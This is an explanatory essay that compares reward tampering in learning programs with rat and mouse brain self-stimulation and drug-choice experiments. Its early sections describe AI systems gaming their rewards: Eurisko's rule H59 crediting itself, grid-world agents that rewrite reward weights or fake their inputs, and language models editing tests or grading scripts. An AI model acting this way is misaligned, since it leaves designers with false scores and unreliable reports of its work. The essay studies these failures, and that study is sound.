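# What animal self-stimulation and enrichment research suggests about reward tampering in learned agents

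## Self-stimulation, enrichment and reward tampering: the terms and the question

In intracranial self-stimulation, an animal works, usually by pressing a lever, for electrical or optical stimulation of its own brain. James Olds and Peter Milner reported it in rats in 1954. In reward tampering, a computer program that learns from a numerical score changes the process that produces the score, or the information fed into that process, and so can score well while neglecting the job its designer intended. AI researchers also call this wireheading, after the wire in the rat's head.

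Several lines of animal research suggest that an animal's other available activities, or the surroundings it grew up in, affect how strongly it pursues a reward of this kind. Much of this research concerns environmental enrichment, which means housing with more space, objects, novelty, exercise or company than a standard laboratory cage. If the rat and the program are alike in more than the terms used to describe them, similar conditions might make a program less likely to tamper. They might also have no effect, or make tampering more likely.

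### Who drew the comparison

Eurisko was an early program that raised its own score. Douglas Lenat built it to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as chip design, and it gave every rule a numerical worth. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that a rule the program had written, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest worth possible, and at first nobody could see why. Closer monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have reached any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually put some of the code in a small protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

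Lenat did not mention rats, but Yampolskiy later compared them with Eurisko in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) and counted Eurisko's self-crediting rule as a case of wireheading. Ring and Orseau had already made a theoretical version of the comparison in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs from the world, including reward, before receiving them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would set the box to deliver the maximum reward at every step. They compared this to human drug use, but added that the agent, unlike a human user, would keep its capacity to reason.

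Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) compares a rat whose presses send current to the reward centre of its brain with an agent whose actions make a delusion box raise the agent's observed reward. Hibbard called this "a precise analogy", at least for agents that have a reward signal. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cautions that mammal brains do not fit the formal model of an agent, although they do generate signals that play a similar part.

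The analogy is precise in its causal structure. In both cases an action leads straight to reward and skips the useful step that normally produces it. That structure alone gives no reason to expect that whatever stops the rat would also stop the program. Researchers have relied on the biology to very different degrees. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) adapts a model of substance addiction in animals to work out when a program would develop something like an addiction. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives a simulated agent a button that resets its artificial needs, and uses the biology "only as motivation".

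### How a reinforcement learner works

A reinforcement learner is a program whose training algorithm adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In animals, a reward is an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Neither definition includes pleasure, and Yampolskiy warns against equating a machine's pursuit of reward with pleasure-seeking in people.

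Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world that shows the parts. An agent moves around a small grid containing rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and it can push the objects by walking into them. The *state* is the position of everything on the grid. An *action* is a step in some direction. At each time step *t* the agent receives the reward

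$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often by assigning a probability to every available action. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode if it follows a given policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t + R_{t+1} + \dots + R_m \mid S_t = s\right].$$

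(Many algorithms also shrink later rewards slightly, using a discount factor just below 1.) Suppose an episode has twenty time steps and the agent needs four moves to push the diamond home. The starting state gives a reward of 0, but its value is 16 under a policy that makes those four moves, because the agent then receives a reward of 1 at each of the sixteen remaining steps. A state with a low immediate reward can have a high value, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and an effective agent chooses by value. This matters for tampering, which may take effort now and bring reward for a long time afterwards.

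The same terms apply to language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself. The reward might be 1 if code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning is the basis of modern reasoning models.

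Most such systems have separate phases for training and use. During training, the algorithm changes the policy's internal parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Developers normally freeze the parameters afterwards, so a score that arrives during use does not change them, and the policy keeps the dispositions it acquired in training. A rat, by contrast, keeps learning while it presses. Everitt and colleagues model the case closest to the rat's, an agent that keeps learning in the environment where it works. They expect many of their conclusions to apply to other training schemes but do not work out the details.

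So when a language model tampers with a grading script after its training has ended, the explanation has to lie in that training. The model may be repeating behavior that was rewarded then. It may also be *reward-seeking*, which means it acts on its beliefs about what will be graded well rather than on what its users or developers want.

### Hacking the reward and tampering with it

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as implemented while failing at what the designer wanted. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) cites a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward, and never headed for the finishing line. The designers had written a score that rewarded the wrong behavior, and the program did not tamper with the scoring system.

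Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the scoring itself. Everitt and colleagues divide it into two types according to what the agent changes.

In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into a number, or the number that comes out. One version of the grid world has two adjustable weights:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

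Each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on a particular tile. At the start the weights are wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. Visiting the human user's tile would correct them. An agent that maximises its observed reward instead avoids the user, steps on the diamond tile to make both weights +1, and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies its input. Here the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's current view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. Once it has covered the view with fakes, it walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

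Everitt and colleagues list the rat's electrode under reward-function tampering, since the current raises the reward directly. Metoyer's button belongs with the taped pictures, because it resets the needs that the reward function takes as input and leaves the function alone. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a language model answers a question, grades its own answer, and receives the grade as its reward. In all three cases a person installed the shortcut. The rat, for example, had only to learn what the lever did. H59 differs because nobody had given Eurisko a way to claim false credit.

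Researchers use these terms differently. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and gaming a badly written score as separate categories, while Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but Africa and Ting point out that the two problems need different solutions. A badly written score needs to be replaced with a better one, while preventing tampering requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. An observer cannot always tell the two apart by watching the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that whether an act counts as reward-function tampering depends on which part of the world one regards as the reward function, and on what the designer assumed the agent would leave alone. For example, a coding model that edits a test file is tampering if the tests were meant to judge it, but not if its job was to repair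 them.

### When pressing counts as compulsion

AI papers tend to describe the rats in strong terms. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forget to eat and sleep. Yampolskiy, drawing on a secondary source, writes that self-stimulation displaces all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and ends in early death. These are claims of compulsion, meaning that the animal keeps taking a reward despite serious harm or the loss of something it otherwise values.

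A high rate of pressing is not by itself evidence of compulsion. Each press delivers only a short burst of current, so a rat has to press often to get much of it, and a bare test box offers little else to do. A hungry rat will also press many times for food pellets, and nobody calls that compulsive. To test for compulsion, an experimenter has to give pressing a bad consequence, such as a foot shock or a missed meal, or offer a good alternative, such as food or a companion. An experimenter who offers an alternative also has to check that the animal goes to it when the current is off. If it doesn't, its staying at the lever when the current is on isn't evidence of compulsion.

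For a learning program, the test must also distinguish whether tampering or the task yields more total reward. If tampering yields more, a learner that tampers is doing what its training pushes it towards, and the designer bears the loss. If the task yields more, a learner that keeps tampering forgoes reward by its own measure, which is much closer to an animal starving beside a full dish. Metoyer draws this distinction and places most earlier work in the first category. A designer can also penalise tampering, as Metoyer does in some runs by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward at every press, and see whether the learner stops.

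### Three meanings of enrichment

Studies use "enrichment" to mean at least three things, and often change them all at once. In Rat Park, the best-known housing experiment, researchers offered morphine to rats living in a large shared enclosure, so the rats had company and things to do both before and while they chose whether to take the drug.

Sometimes "enrichment" refers to how an animal was raised. The animal grows up with companions, objects and room to move, and is then tested in the same plain box as an animal from a standard cage. The nearest equivalent in a program is training diversity, the number of different tasks and settings on which it learned. The match is loose, because a cage also affects an animal's health and its response to stress, and a training set has no comparable effects on a program.

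In other studies, the enrichment is an alternative reward available when the animal makes its choice. For a program, the counterpart is another way to earn reward in the same task, most obviously by doing the task. A better alternative is easier to define precisely for programs than for animals, because task reward and illicit reward are usually added together. An alternative is better when the policy that pursues it has the higher value. But this competition takes place during training. Once developers have frozen a model, reward no longer changes it, and an alternative can influence its behavior only through habits it has already formed or through its predictions of what a grader will reward.

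The third ingredient is novelty, which may hold an animal's attention whatever else an object offers. Programmers imitate this with exploration bonuses, extra reward for reaching something unfamiliar. Some bonuses grow with the error in the program's predictions. Others depend on counts. One that Metoyer uses for comparison is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of times the agent has had the same view in the current episode, so the bonus for a fourth look is half as large as for the first.

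### What each meaning predicts

If varied training protects against tampering, then when two learners differ only in their training and have the same opportunity to tamper, the one with more varied training should tamper less, because it has learned many ways to earn reward by doing the work. There is serious reason to doubt this, because all tasks have reward in common, and varied training could strengthen a general tendency to pursue whatever is scored.

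The prediction about alternatives concerns what happens when the learner's history stays the same but the reward it can get from doing the task as intended changes. Tampering should become rarer as the task becomes easier or better rewarded, and more common as the task becomes too hard to complete. This follows almost directly from the definition of value, provided the learner discovers the better option. A learner that discovers tampering early may never try the task often enough to learn how much reward it gives.

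The prediction for novelty is that adding an exploration bonus reduces tampering, because a reward the agent can give itself at will soon stops being new. Ring and Orseau consider the extreme case of an agent that values only what it learns about its environment. They conclude that it would not use the delusion box consistently, because it can learn very little from a signal it wrote itself. An ordinary exploration bonus is a much weaker safeguard, because it is added to a reward that the agent can still tamper with. It also sends the agent into unfamiliar parts of its environment, where it may find a way to tamper that it would otherwise have missed.

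## Brain-stimulation experiments: when animals keep pressing and when they stop

Late in 1953, in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, an experimenter sent current into a rat's brain each time it approached one corner of an open field about five feet square. The rat kept coming back, becoming the first known to seek brain stimulation, though it had no lever to press. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from James Olds's laboratory, records that the experimenter had more or less expected the current to drive the rat away. Olds's 1956 account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, adds that the rat eventually went elsewhere and fell asleep on the first day, but seemed keener on the corner the next day.

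Olds soon tested this attraction against food. He and his colleagues withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then placed the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of each arm. They stimulated its brain when it was halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without reaching the mash.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, replaced the experimenter's button with a lever. Each rat had three hours in which a press delivered current and half an hour in which it delivered none. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, which lies just above the hypothalamus, spent 75 to 92 per cent of the first period responding and 6 to 21 per cent of the second. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that a 30-second interval counted as responding if the rat pressed at least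 once, so a rat that pressed twice a minute could score 100 per cent. The percentages show that the current was rewarding, but they are a poor measure of how rewarding it was.

### Electrode sites and pressing rates

Later work counted every press. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an early survey of 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for current at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11, and the other 29 had no motivational effect. How fast a rat pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was.

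| Electrode site, from back to front | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum (midbrain) | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

Animals press fastest when the electrode is along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the side of the hypothalamus. Olds thought much of the difference between sites depended on how many reward-related cells the electrode's current reached. In the posterior hypothalamus, raising the current kept adding such cells, and the rat pressed faster. In one part of the septal area, the rate jumped to its maximum at 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150, as if only a thin layer of cells was rewarding and everything beyond it was neutral.

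A rat with an electrode in its brain may press more than once a second or once every twenty seconds. The rats in popular accounts are the fast pressers.

Even animals that press rapidly stop soon after the stimulation ends. In Olds's 1956 account, a rat had been stimulating itself about every five seconds for half an hour when the experimenter switched the current off. It pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found the same pattern with a more selective method. They made dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light, so that pressing a lever for a flash of laser light excited those cells but not their neighbours. The mice learned quickly, and their pressing fell off rapidly once the light stopped coming. High rates of pressing therefore depend on what the lever currently does and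 don't continue out of habit alone.

### How long the pressing lasts

Olds gave some rats continuous access to stimulation for 48 hours. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down early. One with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for a full day. Stimulation at that site satiates, and brain stimulation's reputation as a reward that animals never tire of comes from experiments on the hypothalamus.

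One obvious reason stimulation differs from food is that current does not fill the stomach. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal describes two experiments with Kent Conover that narrow down the reason. In one, they let large amounts of sugar solution collect in rats' guts. The solution lost much of its value to the rats, and some came to dislike it, but brain stimulation lost little or none of its value. In the other, they depleted rats of sodium. Salt water became far more attractive, but the value of the stimulation did not change.

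Shizgal concludes that the brain adjusts the value of each food according to the state of the body before combining it with other rewards into a common measure of worth. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus produces a signal that enters after this adjustment, so a full stomach can lower the value of sugar but has little effect on the stimulation signal.

This doesn't hold everywhere in the brain. Olds tested a castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure in the forebrain. The rat pressed for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but ignored even 55 when its testosterone was low. Hunger raised pressing rates at some sites, and these tended to be the sites where testosterone lowered them. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) reports that satiety weakened self-stimulation at some hypothalamic sites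 in monkeys. However, *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) reports that when mice pressed for optical stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons, their pressing did not decline with satiation the way it does for food.

### What rats will endure and what they will pay

Olds compared rats' drive for brain stimulation with their drive for food, using a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid across the middle. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross the grid for three more at the other. Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks to reach stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

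The rats in this test had always received brain stimulation just before they reached the grid, which may have inflated the result, because recent stimulation makes more stimulation attractive. Shizgal cites two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between stimulation and water. They chose stimulation if they had just been given some for free, and water otherwise.

It can't explain everything, though. Olds also trained rats to run a maze for current. Their first run of each day, when they had received no current since the day before, took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. The rats remembered the reward overnight and ran faster to reach it.

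Pain is one kind of price. Another is the number of presses per reward, which experimenters can raise gradually for any reward and then compare. If *P* is the number of presses each reward costs and *Q* the number of rewards the animal earns, its total work is *P* × *Q*, and the elasticity of its demand is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d \ln Q}{d \ln P}.$$

When ε lies between 0 and −1, demand is inelastic: the animal earns slightly less as the price rises but works harder overall. When ε is below −1, demand is elastic and total work falls. Suppose the price goes from 1 press to 10. A rat that cuts its pellets from 100 to 90 a day now presses 900 times instead of 100. A rat that cuts its bursts of current from 1,000 to 50 now presses 500 times instead of 1,000. (These figures are invented for the illustration.)

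In 1981, Hursh and Natelson compared food and brain stimulation as rewards in a closed economy, where the animal can get the reward only by working for it in the test chamber. Shizgal reports that demand for food was highly inelastic and demand for stimulation highly elastic, meaning that as the rewards became harder to get, rats maintained their food intake but let their intake of stimulation fall.

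The same kind of rat that will cross a painful grid for current gives much of it up when each burst takes many presses, which does not fit well with the image of an animal that cannot stop pressing. An animal starves if it stops working for food, but giving up current does it no physical harm. Shizgal adds that demand for food also becomes elastic when the rat gets free meals in its home cage, so the contrast partly reflects whether the animal can get the reward elsewhere. Yet demand for stimulation is elastic even though it is almost never available elsewhere. Shizgal suspects that the rat cannot learn that the current is scarce because the current carries no information about what kind of thing it is.

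Two results limit this conclusion. When Rossi and colleagues changed the number of presses required for each flash of light, their mice adjusted how fast they pressed, apparently to regulate how much stimulation they received. A small increase in the number required may therefore make an animal press more, even if a large increase would make it stop. The size of the reward also matters. Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins showed in 1965 that rats would press one lever 200 times for access to a second lever that delivered current on every press. A single burst lasts half a second or less, and a rat that refuses to press 200 times for one burst may do so for a whole series.

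Elasticity also predicts how an alternative reward should affect pressing for current. If rats readily trade current for other rewards when the number of presses required changes, then food that takes relatively few presses should draw them away from the current lever. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, gave rats two levers and varied the relative number of presses each reward required. The rats switched most readily when both levers delivered current and least readily between food and water, which meet different needs. Shizgal interprets the data as showing that current was about as good a substitute for food, or for water, as for more current.

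Conover and Shizgal tested choice more directly by letting rats choose between a sugar solution and brain stimulation at different current strengths. When the current was slightly stronger than the minimum a rat would work for, the rats chose the sugar, even though they had worked rather vigorously for the same stimulation when it was the only reward available. When the current was strong enough, they chose it every time. An alternative reward can therefore end self-stimulation completely without punishment, but only up to a certain strength of current.

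### Rats that starved and rats that did not

The claim that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation rests mainly on experiments that offered food and stimulation together in a short session. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats one bar for food and another for stimulation. The rats could eat only during that day's session. Some of the rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent it pressing for stimulation and starved.

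Valenstein and Beer had reported the opposite a year earlier. Their rats could press for current at any hour and always had food within reach, and they ate enough to stay alive.

These experiments differed in at least two ways. The rats that starved had short sessions, and they arrived hungry because the schedule kept food from them for the rest of the day. The rats that survived had neither problem. An experiment to separate the two effects would need equally hungry rats with electrodes in the same place, and would vary only the length of the session.

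Electrode site affects whether a hungry rat chooses current over food. In their account of the early literature, Rossi and Stutz describe a 1965 experiment by Spies in which rats chose between food and current on separate trials. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred the current even during prolonged food deprivation, but rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not. Spies suggested that the current activated the circuits that normally signal food intake, which would remove the hunger without feeding the rat. Routtenberg and Lindy proposed that hypothalamic stimulation suppressed eating by changing the rat's temperature and blood glucose and making it more active.

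If either were right, the starving rat would not want the meal it passes up for current. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this in 16 rats. The rats first learned to press a lever for water in a daily 30-minute session, after going without it for the rest of the day. For the next four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered a 0.3-second burst of current. After a recovery period, Rossi and Stutz switched off the current lever and played each rat's own recorded pattern of stimulation back to it while it worked for water. They then repeated the procedure with food.

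When they could press a lever for brain stimulation, eight of the sixteen rats almost entirely neglected water, and the same eight neglected food. The other eight kept up their intake of both. Giving the rats the same stimulation without their having to press for it did not reduce any rat's pressing for food or water. The rats still wanted to eat during stimulation, and those that neglected food did so only when getting stimulation required them to be at the other lever.

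Other evidence counts against the idea that the current removes hunger, since a current that made rats feel full should have reduced their eating. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that going without food often increased that rate. Olds likewise found that the sites where stimulation increased eating usually had extremely high pressing rates.

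Everitt and colleagues classed the electrode as reward-function tampering. If Spies's explanation were right, the current would be a false report of food, which would make it input tampering. The playback test supports the reward-function classification.

Rossi and Stutz preferred the simpler explanation that the current was a stronger and more immediate reward than food. All eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle or in the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region where its fibres converge. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle. The self-deprivers had also pressed significantly faster for current before any food or water was available. Rossi and Stutz acknowledged that these results can't show whether the electrode's site or the strength of the reward explains the self-deprivation. Separating the two would require a site outside these pathways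 that supports equally fast pressing, and they knew of no successful attempt to find one.

Electrode site therefore explains why some rats in the same short sessions starved themselves and others did not, probably because it determines how strong the reward is. Session length may still matter. Olds's hypothalamic rat pressed for 26 hours before it slept, and a 30-minute session falls entirely within that first stretch of pressing. A rat with food always nearby can eat when it finally tires or wakes up, but a rat whose food disappears after half an hour has to stop pressing while the current is most attractive or miss a day's food. Rossi and Stutz's rats also needed only one press for each burst of stimulation, the lowest possible requirement. The demand experiments suggest that requiring more presses would have sent more of their rats back to the food, although that remains a prediction.

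Yampolskiy's grim summary fits a strong electrode and a restricted meal. It doesn't fit rats in general.

### Mice that accept a shock for stimulation

Food is an awkward test of compulsion because the current competes with it, so recent experiments instead attach a punishment to the stimulation. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, which all of them readily learned to do. When getting the light also meant a mild electric foot shock, some mice stopped and others continued.

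The mice that kept pressing had more active neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in weighing outcomes. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug-controlled receptor to quiet that region, compulsive self-stimulation decreased.

In 2018 the same laboratory traced the difference to the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. These connections were stronger in the mice that persisted. When the researchers strengthened them in mice that had given up, those mice pressed despite the shock. Weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. These manipulations are better evidence of a cause than a difference in activity alone.

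*Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, a later paper on mice that pressed for cocaine, cites the group's earlier evidence against the possibility that the persistent mice felt less pain or that the extra shocks had altered their brains. The two kinds of mice did not differ in pain sensitivity, and the connections did not change in "yoked" mice, which received the same shocks as a partner without controlling them. With cocaine, the cortical connections onto one type of striatal cell strengthened in every mouse during training. After punishment, connections onto a second type also strengthened, but only in the mice that persisted. In the others, the first change faded. So some of the difference between the two groups arose during the conflict between reward and punishment.

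Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, used punishment to study the same question. Mice poked their noses into a hole to receive three seconds of laser stimulation to dopamine neurons. Over eleven daily one-hour sessions, the number of pokes required for each reward rose from one to three. In three further sessions, every third reward came with a half-second shock. An algorithm then sorted the mice into a persistent group and a group that gave up, based on how often they poked and how many rewards they took in the last two punished sessions.

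Before introducing shocks, Yang and colleagues had measured how much work each mouse would do for the laser by raising the requirement step by step until the mouse stopped. The two groups stopped at similar levels, so how hard a mouse worked for stimulation did not predict whether it would accept shocks to get it.

In the persistent mice, however, the shock produced less activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger defensive reactions. Suppressing this area in mice that had given up made them more resistant to the shock, and activating it in persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation.

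This finding makes it less clear that "compulsion" is the right word. If the shock sets off a weaker defensive response in some mice, it may simply deter them less, even if their pain thresholds are normal. The cortical and midbrain findings are compatible, since a mouse could persist because it is more strongly driven to perform the action, less deterred by the threat, or both. The punishment was also light. Only one in three rewards came with a shock, and tolerating that does not show that a mouse would tolerate starvation.

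The sorting also doesn't prove that there are two distinct types of mouse. The method Yang and colleagues used groups the most similar animals together, and it will find groups even where the animals differ only by degree. Still, the spread in persistence is striking, given that all the mice were males of one inbred strain, lived five to a cage and had the same training schedule. Differences in cage type did not cause this spread. With this much individual variation, an enrichment study needs many animals before it can attribute a change in persistence to the housing.

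### The lever and the empty cage

The experimenters installed the shortcut and made sure that the animal would find it. Olds placed his pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the only opening in the box, and rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour even when it delivered nothing. Surgeons aimed the electrodes at places likely to be rewarding. Rossi and Stutz dropped any animal that pressed fewer than 50 times in ten minutes, which removed six of the fourteen rats in their first group. The rates and proportions in these papers therefore describe animals for which the shortcut already worked, and do not measure how often an animal, or a program, would discover one unaided.

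The boxes also held very little. Olds wondered at first whether a rat pressed only because of "some sort of compulsion in a small, confined box", and ran the maze experiments partly to find out. They showed that rats will learn a route to reach the current, but the mazes offered nothing better to do on the way. When later experimenters added an alternative, it was food, water or sugar, which an animal wants more the longer it has gone without. None of them added company, objects to explore or room to run, and the punishment experiments added no second reward. Yang and colleagues' chamber had a second hole where a mouse could poke its nose instead of triggering the laser, but doing so had no effect.

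## Choice experiments: drugs against food, company and novelty

Experiments with a wider choice of alternatives have mostly used drugs instead of electrodes. A rat with a fine tube in a vein presses one lever for cocaine or heroin, and another for sweet water, food, time with another rat or a pause in a series of electric shocks. Most of the animals in such experiments were monkeys until about 2010, when work with rats surged, according to *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025).

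Drugs are relevant because they too produce reward without the animal first obtaining something useful. Sweet water raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a forebrain region involved in learning from reward, through nerves that start at the tongue. Cocaine raises dopamine there by blocking the process that clears it away, even if the rat has found nothing to drink.

A drug still differs from an electrode in three relevant ways. Current reaches its target at once, but cocaine has to travel from the vein to the brain. *Cocaine Serves as a Peripheral Interoceptive Conditioned Stimulus* notes that a delay of one second between a press and its reward can greatly weaken the reward, and that intravenous cocaine is slow by that standard. An animal can also take only so much of a drug. Rats space standard doses of cocaine about four minutes apart, and a dose twelve times as large causes convulsions,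 while a rat may press for current more than once a second. Repeated use of heroin also leads to withdrawal, so a dependent rat may press partly to stop feeling ill, whereas Olds's rat went to sleep when the current stopped.

Withdrawal aside, these differences probably make a drug easier to give up than direct stimulation. About 70 per cent of mice that could stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light kept doing so despite foot shocks, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of mice taking cocaine. Animals might therefore choose an alternative over cocaine but not over stimulation from an electrode.

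### Monkeys that chose cocaine and rats that chose sweet water

The closest drug equivalent of the starving rats is an experiment that Aigner and Balster published in 1978. *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?* (Oxford University Press) reports that rhesus monkeys could choose between an injection of cocaine and a small portion of food every 15 minutes, day and night, and had nothing else to eat. They chose cocaine almost every time. Aigner and Balster stopped the experiment after eight days out of concern for the monkeys' health. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012) reports that the monkeys had lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight by then.

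Short sessions can't explain the monkeys' choices, though they might explain those of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats. With 96 choices a day, a monkey could have chosen food a third of the time and still taken cocaine more than sixty times. But dose does matter. Banks and Negus report that in later experiments monkeys chose cocaine over food more often as the amount per injection rose.

*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) found the opposite preference in rats. The main group were 43 rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and had never had cocaine or saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to a spout of saccharin water. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then made eight choices ten minutes apart, receiving only the reward they chose each time.

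Ninety-four per cent of these rats came to prefer saccharin, and the preference was already clear on the second day. Cocaine was also rewarding, since rats chose it over plain water. But when only the cocaine lever worked, rats did not reliably prefer it until the eleventh day.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to overturn the result. Raising the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference. Requiring eight presses instead of two for either reward strengthened the preference for saccharin. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference slightly but did not reverse it. Eleven other rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, during which their daily intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg. After ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none preferred cocaine.

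The rats still chose cocaine on about 16 per cent of trials and, including the samples, took about three doses a day. Rats with no alternative take about thirty in the same time.

Lenoir and colleagues suggest several reasons why the monkeys behaved so differently. Most monkey experiments offered dry food with little or no sweetness, and some demanded ten times as much work for food as for cocaine. But in one experiment on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Either the pellet was too small or cocaine is more rewarding to monkeys than to rats.

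Results in people vary just as much. The Oxford University Press account describes one experiment in which occasional users typically chose two dollars over up to 100 mg of cocaine to snort. In another, regular crack smokers chose between a five-dollar voucher and a dose to smoke, and they almost always took the drug when offered either of the two highest doses.

### How much the alternative can cost

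Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to cocaine. They first offered 29 rats each reward on its own, requiring three more lever presses after every delivery until the rat stopped. The rats worked up to about twice as many presses per delivery for cocaine as for saccharin. Yet when both levers were available, 24 of the same rats preferred saccharin and five preferred cocaine.

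Cantin and colleagues suspected that the cocaine itself was making the rats press, since it is a stimulant and successive doses build up. They repeated the test in other rats with a ten-minute pause after each reward. Effort for cocaine dropped to the level of effort for saccharin, and these rats still chose saccharin when both were available. In the first group, the difference in effort explained only 15 per cent of the variation in preference. This is another reason to be cautious about ranking electrode sites by pressing rate.

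Cantin and colleagues also increased the number of presses required for saccharin while keeping cocaine at two. The rats chose the two rewards equally often when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required sixteen times as many, 10 of 11 rats had switched to cocaine. Diluting the saccharin also weakened the rats' preference for it, and at the weakest concentration they valued the two rewards about equally. So rats prefer a good alternative to cocaine even when it takes several times as many presses, but the same rats turn to the drug once the alternative requires enough work or becomes poor enough.

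Heroin follows a similar pattern. Kearns describes an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which rats chose heroin over saccharin on about 30 per cent of trials when each required one press. When saccharin required 32 presses, they chose heroin on about 70 per cent of trials, but the share of their presses that went to the saccharin lever also rose, to over 90 per cent. Which reward the rats seemed to prefer therefore depends on whether preference is measured by rewards chosen or by effort.

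### Slow drugs, drugged rats and habits

Cocaine raises dopamine far more than sweet water does, so it is odd that rats choose the sweet water. Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux, where Lenoir and Cantin did their experiments, later proposed that the cocaine takes effect too late.

Lenoir and colleagues had estimated the drug's delay at about six seconds by timing a rat's first visible reaction to an injection. The laboratory's later work suggests that this was much too short. The researchers occasionally withheld a dose after a press and timed how long the rat waited before pressing again, assuming that a rat waits at least as long as it expects the reward to take. The rats waited about 44 seconds on average. If the true delay is close to that, saccharin held back for 18 seconds still arrived well before the drug took effect.

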